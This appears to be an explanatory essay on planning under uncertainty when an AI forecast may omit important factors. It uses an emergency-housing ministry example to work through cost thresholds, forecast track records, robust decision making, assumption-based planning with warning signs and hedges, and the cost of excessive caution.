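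The rule keeps her estimates consistent with each other, but she can't use it to check whether 5% and 35% are sensible. The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts more generally that people can evaluate an outcome unlike anything they have experienced. Paul's doubt seems strongest for events that would change what people value. But a ministry already knows that families without shelter would be bad, whatever the cause.

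It therefore seems reasonable to give a rough probability to a factor no one has thought of. None of these theories provides the number, but many decisions don't need an exact one.

### When a threshold is enough

Suppose the ministry has two plans for the winter. Plan A relies on the AI forecast and uses the existing reception centres. Plan B adds spare capacity. The costs, in millions of pounds beyond the normal budget, are:

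| | The model is complete | The model has a serious omission |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 100 |
| Plan B | 10 | 30 |

If p is the chance of a serious omission, plan A costs 100p on average and plan B costs 10(1 − p) + 30p, or 10 + 20p. B is cheaper when:

100p > 10 + 20p

p > 1/8, or 12.5%

Officials who think the chance is somewhere between 2% and 6% can choose A without agreeing on a figure, and those who think it is between 20% and 50% can choose B. They need a closer estimate only if their range includes 12.5%, and the choice matters least near that figure. At 15%, for example, A costs 15 on average and B costs 13, so wrongly choosing A would cost the ministry only 2 more on average.

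The costs are also estimates, and they can matter more than the probability. If a serious omission would cost plan A only 60, the threshold rises to 25%. If it would cost 200, the threshold falls to about 5.6%. The ministry should therefore put some effort into estimating how badly each plan could fail. That may be easier than estimating the probability, because running out of beds costs about the same whether the cause is a court ruling or something nobody thought of.

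These calculations also assume that the ministry cares only about the average loss. A minister who considers a loss of 100 much more than ten times as bad as a loss of 10 could reasonably choose B at a lower probability.

### What past misses can tell planners

The forecast's record can help the ministry judge which side of the threshold it is on. Suppose the model gives a 90% range with each forecast, so that about 10% of outcomes should fall outside the ranges. In 40 past forecasts, ten outcomes (25%) did. If serious omissions always push the outcome outside the range, and nothing else is wrong with the ranges, the share of forecasts with a serious omission is roughly:

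(25% − 10%) / (100% − 10%) = 17%

The estimated share of 17% is above the 12.5% threshold, so it favours plan B, but only weakly. With 40 forecasts, the true share could easily be anywhere from 2% to 32%. The ministry would need more than 500 forecasts to distinguish 17% from 12.5% with reasonable confidence. The record would be more useful if the threshold were 50%, because even 40 forecasts would probably be enough to rule out a share that high.

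The figure can also mislead in other ways:

- **The ranges may be wrong for another reason.** A model can include every important factor and still state ranges that are too narrow. It can also state ranges so wide that an omission never pushes the outcome outside them, which could happen with AI forecasters that greatly overestimate the upper end when growth is fast.
- **Some misses don't matter.** If half the misses were winters with unusually few applications, they are no reason to pay for spare beds.
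- **The next case may be different.** Forecasts made before a change in housing law may say little about how often the model will miss afterwards.
- **People tend to study failures.** An inquiry that looks only at forecasts that went badly wrong will find omissions in many of them, just as Stanford found missing alternatives in theories that scientists had already replaced.

Wessel and colleagues tested forecasts of record heat and found that the physics-based ensemble was often too cool. The test counted only days that had broken a record, so an official who applied its miss rate to ordinary summer days would greatly overestimate the risk of a miss. The ministry should estimate that risk from every forecast of the same kind, including those that have been forgotten.

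### Testing plans against many futures

When planners can't agree on the probabilities, they can look for a plan that works reasonably well in many futures. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method for this called robust decision making. Planners who use it start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, whereas planners usually start with a forecast and find the best plan for it.

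*Water Utility Framework* divides the method into five stages. For emergency housing, they might go as follows:

1. The planners and the people affected agree on the goal, the possible plans and the main uncertainties. Here a plan fails if applications exceed its capacity.
2. A simulation tests the plans in many futures. Suppose the forecast is 40,000 applications. Rents may add 0, 4,000 or 8,000, unemployment may add 0, 4,000 or 8,000, and a court ruling may add 0 or 15,000. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 futures.
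3. The planners look for what the failures have in common.
4. They design new plans to deal with those failures.
5. They compare the plans' remaining failures with their costs.

The results would be:

| Plan | Capacity | Futures in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Existing centres | 50,000 | 12 of 18 |
| One extra centre | 60,000 | 6 of 18 |
| Extra centre and reserved hotel rooms | 70,000 | 1 of 18 |

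The existing centres fail in all nine futures in which the court rules for the families. Without that ruling, they fail only in the three futures in which rents and unemployment both rise and at least one of them adds 8,000. The extra centre fails only if the court rules for the families and rents and unemployment together add at least 8,000.

These counts aren't probabilities. The existing centres fail in two-thirds of the futures only because the planners included the court ruling in half of all the futures. If the ruling has a 5% chance, most of those failures are unlikely. The planners still have to judge whether the futures in which a plan fails are likely enough to justify the next, more expensive plan. The simulation makes that judgment easier by showing which futures to consider.

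In *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans*, for example, Groves, Bloom and colleagues (2013) worked with the El Dorado Irrigation District, a California water agency in the Sierra Nevada foothills. According to SEI's summary of the study, they tested the district's long-term plan in more than 50 futures, with different assumptions about climate, urban growth and whether important new water supplies would become available.

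The plan was highly reliable if the climate stayed as it had been and the district carried out the plan successfully, but it had serious weaknesses otherwise. In the eastern part of the district, it failed in conditions only slightly drier than the historical record, even with the new supplies. Groves and colleagues found that more efficient water use in towns and more surface storage would reduce some of these weaknesses. The district could see that a small change in climate would cause trouble, without first agreeing on how likely each climate was. The results came from a simulation, so they don't show that the district later avoided any shortages.

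### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation itself can omit a factor. All 18 housing futures assume that the centres can find enough staff. If a flu outbreak kept a third of the staff at home, every plan could fail. Running the simulation with millions of combinations of rent, unemployment and court rulings would not reveal that risk. New York's fire-station formula had a similar gap, since it took the number of alarms as given.

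The planners can partly allow for this by adding a shock to the simulation without naming its cause. With another 10,000 applications in every future, the existing centres fail in 17 of the 18 futures, the extra centre in 12, and the extra centre with hotel rooms in six. The shock serves as a catch-all, but its size is a guess and it covers only surprises that act like extra applications. A staff shortage would need a separate test that reduces capacity.

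Steele and Stefánsson see a similar aim in scenario planning generally. If the scenarios are broad enough, later discoveries should only fill in details without changing the choice of plan. The method fails when a discovery changes how the plans compare. In the housing example, hotel rooms might look like the safest option until the ministry discovers that the largest hotel company has sold its rooms to another department.

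### Warning signs and hedges

The ministry can also choose a plan now and prepare to change it. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed a method for this, called assumption-based planning, for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions the plan depends on, then concentrate on those that could plausibly fail within the plan's lifetime and would force a major change if they did. For each one, they choose a warning sign and prepare a hedging action, which limits the damage if the assumption fails. They may also take shaping actions to make the assumption more likely to hold.

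Suppose the ministry chooses to rely on the existing centres because an AI model forecasts 40,000 applications. Its list might look like this:

| Assumption | Warning sign | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|
| The court won't make more families eligible | The court rules for the families | Reserve an empty building that could open in four weeks |
| The largest landlord will stay in business | The landlord misses a loan payment | Agree in advance who would take over its tenancies |
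| The model has left out nothing else important | Weekly applications exceed the top of the model's 90% range two weeks in a row | Keep a list of hotels that would accept families at short notice |

As a shaping action, the ministry could also help the landlord renegotiate its loans.

The last row matters most for a factor nobody has thought of, because officials can notice that the forecast is failing before anyone knows why. In the ozone case, measurements showed a problem before scientists could explain it. The ministry should write down what will trigger it to reconsider the decision, such as "If any of these signs appears, the minister will decide within five working days whether to open the extra centre." Without a deadline and a named person, everyone may notice the sign and assume someone else is dealing with it.

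The trigger has to balance false alarms against delay. If the model's ranges are accurate, applications will exceed the top of the range in about 5% of weeks. Over 26 weeks, a trigger that needs only one such week has a 74% chance of going off by luck. Requiring two in a row reduces that to about 6%, but the ministry may lose a week when the problem is real. The 6% figure assumes that one week's error doesn't affect the next, so a cold spell that lasts a fortnight would make false alarms more likely.

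Robust decision making can help planners choose the trigger for changing course, because it shows the conditions in which a plan starts to fail. *Climate Change and Water Utility Planning* describes how the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California used the method to identify such triggers.

A hedge is worth paying for only if the warning is likely to arrive in time. Take plan A from the earlier example, which costs 100 if there is a serious omission, and add a hedge that costs 3. Suppose the warning signs catch 60% of serious omissions early enough for the hedge to reduce the 100 to 40. The average cost of the hedged plan is:

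3 + p(0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 100) = 3 + 64p

The hedged plan is therefore the cheapest of the three when p is between about 8% and 16%, the range where the ministry would find it hardest to choose between A and B. If the signs catch only 30% of omissions in time, the hedged plan's cost becomes 3 + 82p and it is never the cheapest. Nobody can watch directly for a factor that nobody has thought of, so a ministry that worries mainly about such a factor should probably assume the signs will catch few omissions in time and consider paying for plan B's spare capacity from the start.

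### Caution has a price

Someone who dislikes a plan can always say that the model may have left something out. No amount of research can prove them wrong, so if this objection were enough to stop a plan, a ministry would never act on a forecast.

The possibility that something is missing applies to every option. Steele and Stefánsson show this with solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Their decision table has a column for outcomes nobody has thought of, with one entry for going ahead and another for holding back. Holding back could also lead to surprises, since the planet would keep warming. They allow that a policymaker might still hold back because the unknown outcomes of going ahead seem worse, perhaps because unforeseen effects of major new technologies have often been harmful. But that argument depends on a difference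 between the two options, which other people can examine.

In the housing example, suppose a serious omission would add 100 to the cost of either plan. Plan A would then cost 0 or 100, and plan B 10 or 110. A would be 10 cheaper whatever the chance of an omission, so the possibility of one would be no reason to prefer B. It is a reason in the original example only because B's spare beds make an omission less harmful. If the ministry ignores the AI and keeps last year's capacity, it is still relying on a forecast, that this winter will be like the last one.

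An official who recommends caution should also state what it costs. If the chance of a serious omission is 5%, plan A costs £5 million on average and plan B costs £11 million. A ministry that chose B in 20 such decisions would spend on average £120 million more than if it had chosen A, money that could have housed families in ordinary winters. The waste would be hard to notice, because the spare beds would look like sensible insurance after each quiet winter. An official who accepts the costs in the table and still prefers B is in effect claiming that the chance of an omission is above 12.5% or that large losses deserve extra weight. The minister can ask for evidence that the chance is that high, and decide whether to give large losses extra weight.

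The ministry can assess a delay in the same way. Suppose p is 12.5%, so both plans cost £12.5 million on average. If a month's review would show for certain whether the model had a serious omission, the ministry could choose A if it didn't and B if it did. The average cost would fall to 0.125 × £30 million, or £3.75 million, so the review would be worth up to £8.75 million. A review with only a one in five chance of settling the question, and that would otherwise reveal nothing, would be worth up to £1.75 million. Those sums have to cover both the review itself and any cost or harm from waiting, including to any families who go without a bed that month.
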